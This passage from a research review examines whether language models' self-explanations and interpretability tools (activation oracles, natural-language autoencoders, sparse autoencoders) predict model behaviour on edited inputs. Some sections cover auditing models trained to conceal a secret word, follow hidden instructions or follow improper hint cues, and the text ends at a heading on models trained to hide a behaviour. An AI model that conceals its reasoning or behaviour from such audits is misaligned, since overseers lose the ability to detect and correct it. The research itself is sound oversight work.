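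Five language models acted as observers and predicted each new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. The tested models answered correctly only about 58% of the time, so an observer gained little advantage by simply trying to solve the task.

### How much the explanations helped

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. The normalised gain, the share of the observers' errors that the explanations removed, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows ten of the models. Its last column gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues class as highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them.

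| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
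| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Very small models explained themselves badly, but beyond a modest size, explanations no longer improved as models got larger. Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain, and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a little and made no clear difference for GPT-5.2.

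For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers could also show observers the full chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. This was less helpful for predicting the model's behaviour than the explanation was. The chains of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, and the model had been asked to name the important features only in the explanation. Seeing more of a model's reasoning therefore does not always lead to better predictions, even if that reasoning is closer to what produced the answer.

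The gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on the diabetes records but 6.0% on the driverless-car dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. In a separate test on questions about social stereotypes, such as whether the professor or the truck driver is incompetent, the gains were 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma-3-27B. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* found in 2024 that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. A good score on medical records therefore doesn't show that the same model's explanations of its moral choices can be trusted.

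Explanations also helped less when the changed record differed more from the original. For Qwen3-32B, the gain fell steadily as the researchers let up to one, then three, then five features differ. An explanation of one answer seems to describe the model's behaviour mainly in similar cases.

The models' stated confidence was a better guide to how much an explanation helped. Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points when the model rated its confidence high, 10.2 when medium and 4.5 when low, although models rarely chose "low". This result is odd because confidence was not correlated with correct answers. The pattern held for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, but not for several of the smaller open models.

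### Explanations written by another model

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped the observers, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used the top three models from each family. The table gives the average normalised gains, with 95% intervals for the difference.

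| Family of the explained model | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

In every model family, self-explanations helped observers predict a model's behaviour more than explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The difference was small, ranging from 5% of the full gain for Gemma 3 to 12% for GPT-5. The unrelated models' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what observers learned was useful description that did not have to come from the model itself.

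One case shows where the remaining tenth can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited low salary, junior position, age and education. In the changed record, the employee had been at the company longer and had more education. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

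Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. Some models write hidden reasoning before answering, and they could get this knowledge by summarising that reasoning. This cannot be the only source, because the Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest. When the researchers switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning, its own explanations still beat Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 8.9 points, with a wide interval of 4.5 to 13.2.

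The same result could arise without the model examining its own processing. A model that associates short tenure with leaving will use that association both when it makes a prediction and when it explains why an employee might leave, so its explanation will match its behaviour better than another model's would. The researchers also write that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. Their test does not show this, because the other models had only one of its answers. A fairer comparison would use an explainer that had studied hundreds of the model's answers and could have noticed how much weight the model gives to tenure. The swap does establish that self-explanations carry some information specific to the model.

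### Explanations that mislead every observer

Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were highly misleading by the definition above. The definition is based only on predictions made with the explanation, so it includes cases in which all five observers would have been wrong without it too. Some models also answer inconsistently, and every observer would mispredict a fluke answer. The figures are therefore better read as an upper limit on how often an explanation misled all five observers.

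The observers' errors are not independent. If each observer were wrong on a random 19% of items, which is about the average error rate for the better models, all five would be wrong together on only 0.02% of items (0.19⁵). The actual rate is hundreds of times higher. Either the explanations misled the observers in the same direction, or some changed questions had answers that nobody expected.

The researchers calculated a relative risk for each feature by dividing the rate of highly misleading explanations when the feature differed between the two records by the rate when it was the same. In the income data, race, sex and age all had a relative risk of about 1, meaning no increase, although training to avoid bias might be expected to make models hide their use of race or sex. In the breast cancer data, radiation therapy had a relative risk of 1.83. The failures on these records look more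 like difficulty in describing a medical judgement than concealment, though none of the models had an evident reason to conceal anything. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a model that did.

### Reworded questions and human observers

The observers in that study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Hong and Roth, also used people as observers, with questions from StrategyQA. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, but people saw only GPT-4's.

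The researchers obtained changed questions in seven ways. Three sets came from language models, which wrote new questions much as in Chen and colleagues' method. The other four applied ideas from pragmatics, the study of how context and unstated assumptions affect meaning:

- changing an assumption, for example by turning a question about a visit by the king of France into one about a French president
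- replacing a key term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car"
- replacing a quantifier, such as "all" with "some"
- adding one or two relevant facts to the question.

Overall, the 28 participants gained only 2 points from explanations but became much more confident. In the breakdown, the explanations mattered little compared with the type of question. Each row is based on 100 changed questions.

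| Source of the changed question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed assumption | 36 | 40 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| Replaced term | 76 | 80 |
| Added facts | 76 | 82 |
| Replaced quantifier | 82 | 84 |

Without explanations, people's accuracy in predicting the model's answers ranged from 36% to 82%, and explanations changed it by at most 6 points. When the new question changed an assumption, people did worse than chance with or without an explanation. One participant noted that GPT-4's explanation relied on all conditions being met, while the new question altered a condition, and could not tell whether the model would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For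 example, a participant used an explanation about free school lunches for eligible pupils to predict the model's answer on whether few pupils are guaranteed lunch.

Explanations helped the two model observers far more than they helped people, but the best questions for testing the explanations differed between the two models. The weaker observer gained most from questions with replaced terms in four of six settings, while questions with replaced quantifiers were among the best for the stronger one. Chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations helped about equally.

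The study did not compare self-explanations with explanations from other models, so its gains are evidence only that self-explanations are useful. It provides little evidence that they are useful to people.

### Written reasoning against highlighted text

A fluent self-explanation might contain less information than a plain list of the words that influenced the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also by Hong and Roth, applied the same test to both. It explained the answers of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. In each of the 1,204 pairs, the changed question was another question about the same passage, chosen at random, rather than an edit in the usual sense. The observer, GPT-5-mini, had to predict the model's answer word for word.

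A program made the highlights by altering parts of the passage to see which ones affected the answer. It then inserted the most influential part into a fixed sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the change in exact matches, in percentage points, compared with no explanation.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
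| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and words together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Highlights reworded by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Post-hoc explanation by the model | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought by the model | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Rewording the highlights removed almost all of their benefit, so fluency clearly did not help. The large gain from chains of thought needs more caution, because the observer had the passage in both conditions and it is hard to see why the reasoning behind one answer should reveal so much about the answer to a different question. In one of the paper's examples, the new question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought includes the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which is reasoning about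 the new question. If observers often saw text like this, part of the gain came from leaked reasoning about the new question.

Hong and Roth offer a second experiment as evidence that leakage alone does not explain their results. They trained a smaller model to imitate each explained model, with or without that model's explanations as extra training data, then tested it on the changed questions without any explanations. Only chains of thought consistently improved the imitation.

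They also gave the observer one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised matches between the predictions and the actual answers by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task. A smaller part is specific to the model, as in the swaps by Mayne and colleagues.

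### Summaries and medical advice

Yes-or-no answers are easy to score, but people mostly use language models to write longer texts, and nobody can predict a whole summary word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether specific information appears where the explanation implies it should.

They had GPT-4 Turbo summarise news articles and answer patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website, explaining its approach each time. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote three new inputs for each explanation and split the explanation into small units, such as "the key event" or "quotes". For summaries, a new input x′ counts only if it contains every unit of the explanation e. If M(x′) is the model's output on that input, then

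precision = (units of e that appear in M(x′)) / (all units of e)

If an explanation has four units and three of them appear in the new summary, precision is 0.75. For medical advice, the patient's details are the units that must appear in the input, and the suggestions are the units that should appear in the output.

Human annotators found a precision of 0.81 for summaries when the explanation came first and 0.89 when it came afterwards. For medical advice, the figures were 0.51 and 0.59. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models can describe a skill, such as summarising, more reliably than decisions that draw on stored knowledge. They point out that a small change in a patient's account, such as a new high-caffeine supplement, can rightly lead to very different advice.

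The study has no baseline without explanations, and the two tasks differ in how much a reader could guess. The researchers told the model to keep its explanations of summaries general, and almost anyone would expect a news summary to contain the key event. An observer may therefore learn nothing new from such units, even with a precision of 0.89. A particular treatment named in a medical explanation is harder to guess, so a precision of 0.59 could be more informative. The medical test also had more faults. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into units, against 96% for summaries, and only 52 of its 90 new medical questions contained all the required details.

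These results show how closely GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour matched its explanations, but without a baseline or a swap they cannot show that the explanations were useful, let alone that the model had any self-knowledge.

### Why the gains differ so much

Part of the difference comes from the units, but a large gap remains after conversion. As a normalised gain, the human result from StrategyQA is (0.634 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), or about 5%, compared with 11% to 37% for model observers in the study of real records.

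One likely reason is that the observers differed, since people and language models made different predictions even on the same StrategyQA items. Another is that the inputs differed. Two patients' records list the same features, so an explanation that mentions one patient's blood pressure applies directly to the other, whereas an explanation of whether a cheetah could outrun a car may contain nothing relevant to the next question.

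The way researchers ask for an explanation can also affect the behaviour they are testing. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites earlier findings that asking for an explanation, or even including the words "Please answer this question", can make a model's answers less accurate. A model that has to explain one answer but not the next may behave differently for that reason alone.

### Asking a model which edit would change its answer

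All these tests supply the changed input, but a model can also supply one itself by stating what change to the input would reverse its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who asks a model what would have changed its prediction that a 60-year-old man is at high risk of heart disease. The model might reply that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135.

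They call such an edit valid if the model gives the opposite answer to the edited input in a new conversation, where it cannot see its first answer, and minimal if no smaller edit would change the answer. Nobody can try every smaller edit to free text, so the researchers used simple datasets in which they could. One describes people only by age and education, in 1,920 combinations, and the model predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000. The others cover house prices and heart disease, with four features each. Running a model on every combination gives its complete decision boundary.

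The distance d between two inputs is Gower's distance, which divides the difference in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. Ages run from 17 to 96, so changing only a person's age by 20 years gives (20/79 + 0) / 2, or about 0.13. If z is the original input, z′ the model's edit and z* the closest input with the opposite answer, then

excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

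The excess is 0 for a minimal edit, and the researchers average it over valid edits only.

One study tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When the models were simply asked for an edit that would change their answer, 97.1% of their edits to the income data were valid on average, but the edits were much larger than necessary. When they were asked for the smallest such edit, only 36.3% were valid, because the edits were often too small to change the answer.

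The first request is easy to satisfy without knowing where the boundary is. When asked to change a house's features so that its predicted price exceeded $1.5 million, o3 set every feature to its largest value in the dataset in 46% of cases. Nearly anyone would expect a house with 10,000 square feet and four floors to be expensive, so a valid edit like this doesn't show where the model's boundary is. On the heart disease data, o3's edits were always valid but overshot the boundary by an average of half the dataset's span.

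The second request requires the model to predict roughly where its answer changes. On this request, o3's valid edits overshot by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, but about 60% of its edits on the income data failed to change the answer. Across all models and datasets, 14.9% of the edits were exactly minimal, compared with 2.9% for the first request.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested several explanations for the failure:

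- The boundary might move between runs. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording.
- Models might be unable to calculate the distance. When they had to pick the closest of four houses, o3 was always right and two other reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time, yet all three failed the main task.
- Models might not try to predict themselves. In 30 chains of thought by a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never asked whether it would itself change its answer. It treated the boundary as belonging to some other system.

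Telling the DeepSeek model to predict its own answer at each step raised the validity of its edits to the house data only from 21.4% to 23.3%, so a misunderstood instruction does not fully explain the problem. The researchers point out that ordinary training rewards a model for knowledge of the world but never for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation.

This is the clearest evidence against detailed self-knowledge, but it fits with the gains on real records. An observer can often predict the next patient's result knowing only which features matter and in which direction, but naming a minimal edit also requires knowing the threshold. A model can correctly explain that age raised its estimate of someone's income and still give the wrong age at which its answer would change.

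### Training models to explain themselves better

If ordinary training gives models little reason to learn about themselves, different training might give them more. Models' explanations already improve somewhat during ordinary training. Mayne and colleagues tested versions of the Olmo 3 family of models that its developers had published from successive stages of training. The normalised gain was flat or fell during the early stages, when the model learns to continue text, and rose during the later ones, when it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. It reached 34.3% for the final 32-billion-parameter reasoning version. The rise may reflect better writing as much as better self-knowledge, because the researchers did not report results with swapped explanations for each stage.

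In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts directly train models to write reasoning from which an observer can predict their answers to changed inputs. The predictions improved much more on hint tests than on ordinary questions. One likely reason is that a model can do well on hint tests by learning one habit, mentioning the hint when it follows one. On ordinary questions, it would need to describe a different set of reasons each time.

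The habit is useful for catching models that follow improper cues, but it is narrow. It also leaves open the question of self-knowledge, because rewarding a model for predictability may teach it either to describe its existing behaviour more accurately or to change its behaviour to fit explanations that are easy to give. Observers would predict better in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers could check whether the new explanations also predict the answers the model gave before training.

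## Tests of feature attributions, concept methods and tools that read activations

An explanation can also come from a separate method that analyses the model. Feature attributions, which score parts of the input such as words, gave mixed results in the studies described so far. Concept methods estimate how much an output depends on something more abstract, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review. Other tools read a model's activations and describe what they represent. Researchers have also tested these methods with edited inputs.

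### Measured effects of editing a restaurant review

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a collection of edited restaurant reviews for testing concept methods. Crowd workers rewrote 2,299 reviews from the website OpenTable as if one aspect of the visit had been different. The four aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or not mentioned. With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts. Five workers rated each text from one to five stars.

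In a simplified example, the original review is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", with four stars. When the edit makes the food bad, the review begins "Terrible lobster, excellent decor" and gets two stars. When the edit removes the mention of food, the review gets three stars.

Let N(x) be a classifier's scores for a review x, with one score for each star rating. If x′ is the version in which one aspect has the new value c′, the measured effect of the edit is N(x′) − N(x). A concept method sees only the original review and supplies its own estimate of the effect, E(x, c′). Its error is the average distance between the two over all pairs in the dataset D:

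error = (1/|D|) × Σ Dist(N(x′) − N(x), E(x, c′))

Suppose a simpler classifier outputs a single number, which falls from 4.1 to 2.3 when the food becomes bad. The measured effect is −1.8, so a method that estimates −0.5 has an error of 1.3 on this pair. Abraham and colleagues used three distance measures that treat the direction and size of an effect differently, and the results largely agreed.

In this test, the method has to estimate how far each score will move, not just give a yes-or-no prediction. Its estimates need a baseline for the same reason that an observer's predictions do. One baseline is to find another real review with the aspect values that the edited review would have, and use the classifier's output on that review as the estimate of its output on the edit. For the lobster review edited to have bad food, the match would be a review of another restaurant with bad food, good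 decor and rude service.

The concept methods ranged from simple averages to techniques that use the classifier's internals. One of the simplest subtracts the classifier's average output on reviews with bad food from its average output on reviews with good food. If restaurants with bad food also tend to have bad service, the result mixes the effects of food and service. S-Learner reduces this problem by fitting a small model that predicts the classifier's output from all four aspects at once. TCAV finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to an aspect and measures how sensitive each output score is to movement in that direction. SHAP, a feature attribution method, divides the credit for an output among parts of the input, and ConceptSHAP extends this to concepts.

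Abraham and colleagues report that most of the methods could not beat a simple baseline. Some of the error may come from using a method for something it was not designed to do. TCAV's output, for example, depends on the review and the aspect but not on the aspect's new value, so its estimate is the same whether an edit makes the review negative about the food or removes any mention of it.

The researchers also chose the four aspects in advance, so each method started with a list of concepts to consider. When a language model does something odd in an ordinary conversation, nobody has a list of possible causes.

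### Finding unexpected behaviour and its causes

Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and runs experiments to find out what causes it. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study, called the target, responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts. Most of these come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
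2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question with which another model can detect the behaviour in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** Opus 4.6 edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways. For each edit, the target gives 30 new responses, and the pipeline measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
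4. **Verify.** A language model judges how well the experiments support the explanation that Opus 4.6 proposes.

An investigation of this kind cost about $1.90. One produced the earlier example in which Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min". The full set of edits shows more about why the model made that error.

| Edit | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
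| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% |

The explanation "the name 'max' causes the error" correctly predicts the result of renaming both parameters, but not the result of renaming only "min", which nearly eliminates the error even though "max" is still there. The error mostly depends on having both names, or another pair that suggests a range.

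Other investigations found equally specific causes. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was replaced with "I love being accepted".

Karvonen and colleagues think many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong or incomplete, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers in their tests.

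### Turning experiments into claims

Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. A claim describes a behaviour, its original rate and an edit, and states that the edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the rate changed by at least 50 points and false if it changed by at most 15. The model that describes the edit is not shown the result, so its wording cannot reveal whether the claim is true.

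Three filters then remove claims that would make poor test items. For Gemma-3-27B, they reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

| Filter | What it keeps | Claims left |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete cause | behaviours with a specific cause that someone could state | 1,637 |
| Reproducible result | edits that have the same effect when an agent carries them out again | 1,433 |
| Single change | edits that change one thing | 1,294 |

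The first figure also reflects balancing the numbers of true and false claims. For example, this filter removes a story that always has the same character name when several loosely related elements appear in the prompt. The claims describe edits in general terms, such as changing an athlete to a musician, and people could make such an edit in many ways, so the reproducibility filter removes behaviour that depends on one particular wording. The last filter deals with confounded edits, which are easy to make by accident in a prompt of more than a thousand tokens.

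Filtering may reduce what a tool can add, because a cause that is easy to state may also be easy to guess from the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues therefore repeated the main tests on all the claims.

### How the three tools work

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. They chose these tools because auditors had successfully used them to find behaviour that researchers had planted in models.

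An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, which shares a lead author with the CHIVE study, start from a copy of the target. They write a prompt that contains placeholders followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and add the target's activations at the placeholders. If hᵢ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder i and vᵢ is the activation from the target, the new value is

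hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ × vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales the target's activation to the length of the oracle's own, so activations from different sources have a similar influence.

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the passage that produced the activations.

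*Activation Oracles* then tests whether this skill carries over to models with secrets. In one test, the target has learned to help a user guess a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, where the target follows a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. Oracles often guess wrongly, and a wrong answer can look as confident as a right one because their training does not teach them to express doubt.

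A natural-language autoencoder requires no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation, giving the estimate AR(z). Training reduces the average squared error,

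L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The idea is that a description from which a model can rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the remaining error was 20% to 40% of what guessing the average would give.

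This objective does not require descriptions to be true. One description, produced for a text about Korean historical records, named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable when they appeared at several neighbouring positions. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion by other means.

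A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, and a program generates a short label for each feature from examples. In the CHIVE test, the observer received the labels of the 15 most active features at every position it selected.

### No gain over reading the transcript

The observer was a language model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main tests. It read the conversation and a claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In every condition except the baseline, it could also use one of the tools up to five times before answering.

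Karvonen and colleagues scored the probabilities by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. An observer that guesses at random scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-27B with observers from three companies.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
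|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any observer's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's much worse. Using observers from other companies also answers the objection that Claude models might be unusually good at judging the claims because Claude models wrote them.

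The result held under several changes to the test. Karvonen and colleagues allowed 2, 5 or 10 uses of a tool and descriptions at 16, 32 or 64 positions at a time. With Opus 4.8, the change in AUROC was always between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. Two other changes did not help. On short transcripts, they gave the observer the autoencoder's descriptions for every position, in case it had been choosing the wrong ones. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool.

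The tools also failed to help on Qwen3-8B, whether its written reasoning was on or off. On the unfiltered Gemma claims, scores were a few points lower overall and the tools still gave no gain, so the filters do not explain the result.

### Why the descriptions did not help

The observers did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than 80% of these changes were towards "the edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so a test made up mostly of ineffective edits would have made the autoencoder look useful.

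The same tendency helped in one case and hurt in another. In the case where it helped, Gemma recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The edit added a requirement that the chatbot respond to questions in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between programs that can generate text and those that can't, so the observer lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25. Gemma did keep recommending a program that cannot generate text.

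In the other case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The autoencoder described the model as listing famous streamers, which is plausible because xqc is one. After reading this, the observer lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

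Karvonen and colleagues looked for a more general reason by examining the 479 true claims in a subset. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 claims. When the researchers checked every position in the transcripts, instead of just those the observer had selected, the rate rose to only 1.2%.

Weaker clues were more common. A language model that did not know which claims were true found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The clues alone predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.60, while the observer reached 0.77 from the transcript. Adding the clues to the observer's prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001. The descriptions contained some relevant information, but nearly all of it was already in the transcript. This analysis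 relies on language models as judges, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

### Training models to predict the effect of edits

The experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to answer "yes" or "no" to claims about their own behaviour. Each claim followed one of the model's own conversations. They used about 37,000 claims for the smaller model and 40,000 for the larger. The larger model was also the investigator that produced its own training data, so its improvement could not have come from copying a stronger model.

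Both models improved substantially on new claims of the same kind, and their AUROC came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. The same was true for claims based on conversations from Petri, an automated tool that steers a model through scenarios designed to reveal unsafe behaviour.

The researchers also used hint tests, which were not part of the training. The model was given a conversation containing a hint and predicted whether removing the hint would change its answer. Removing the hint changed the answer in half the cases. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the published error rates.

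| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, cue in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the small model nearly always predicted that its answer would change, and the large one rarely did. The large model still tended not to answer "yes" after training, so its accuracy understates how well it could rank the cases.

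Training is unlikely to have improved these predictions mainly by changing the model's behaviour to fit them, because the correct answers describe the original model. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary responses almost unchanged. This version predicted the effects of edits no better than the one trained without the penalty, so changes in behaviour had apparently not made the training less effective.

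To look for self-knowledge, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and repeated the experiment with claims about Llama. A model that could draw on information about itself should have done better than the other model on claims about itself. Neither model did. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found that models' own explanations had a small advantage over other models' explanations. Karvonen and colleagues report that earlier work by Li and colleagues also found an advantage for self-prediction, in hint tests with the same two models. They suggest that such effects may be fragile, or may take more training data to appear when the behaviour is varied.

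Training models to write full explanations was less successful. Before training, the models' explanations did not help any of five observers. After training, they helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones worse, because they described specific edits confidently and were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues got a much more favourable result on medical and employment records. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference may be due to the type of task, because CHIVE deals with unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations.

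### How much better a tool could have done

A tool cannot improve predictions if the transcript already contains all the information that makes the result predictable. Karvonen and colleagues do not know the highest achievable score, because some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

On the unfiltered claims, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.015 higher than Opus 4.8 and the trained Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.033 higher, so Opus 4.8 had not reached the limit on those claims. The advantage came mostly from behaviour with vague causes, which the filters remove. But the trained models had learned from tens of thousands of experiments and could have picked up general patterns in the target's behaviour, such as which kinds of edit tend to matter. A description of the activations in one conversation may not contain that information.

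The rule against changing the prompt or the activations also limits what the null result covers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder without this rule. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot, and the description of its activations suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. At a high enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, but it tested a causal claim that the description alone could not establish.

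The rule is reasonable for a prediction test, but researchers who investigate a model in practice do not have to follow it.

The test also doesn't measure whether explanations can suggest causes that nobody has thought of. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to find faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in another language.

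Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary for such discoveries. They described four published cases to two older Claude models without mentioning the causes, and asked for five guesses at each cause. For each case, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The test covered only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. A tool might also still help an investigator choose among the guesses.

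The null result applies only to particular versions of the tools on two fairly small models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that better versions might reveal causal links, perhaps after training on CHIVE's own data. The links may also not be in the activations at all, and finding them may require access to the model's weights or the connections between its parts.

### Models trained to hide a behaviour

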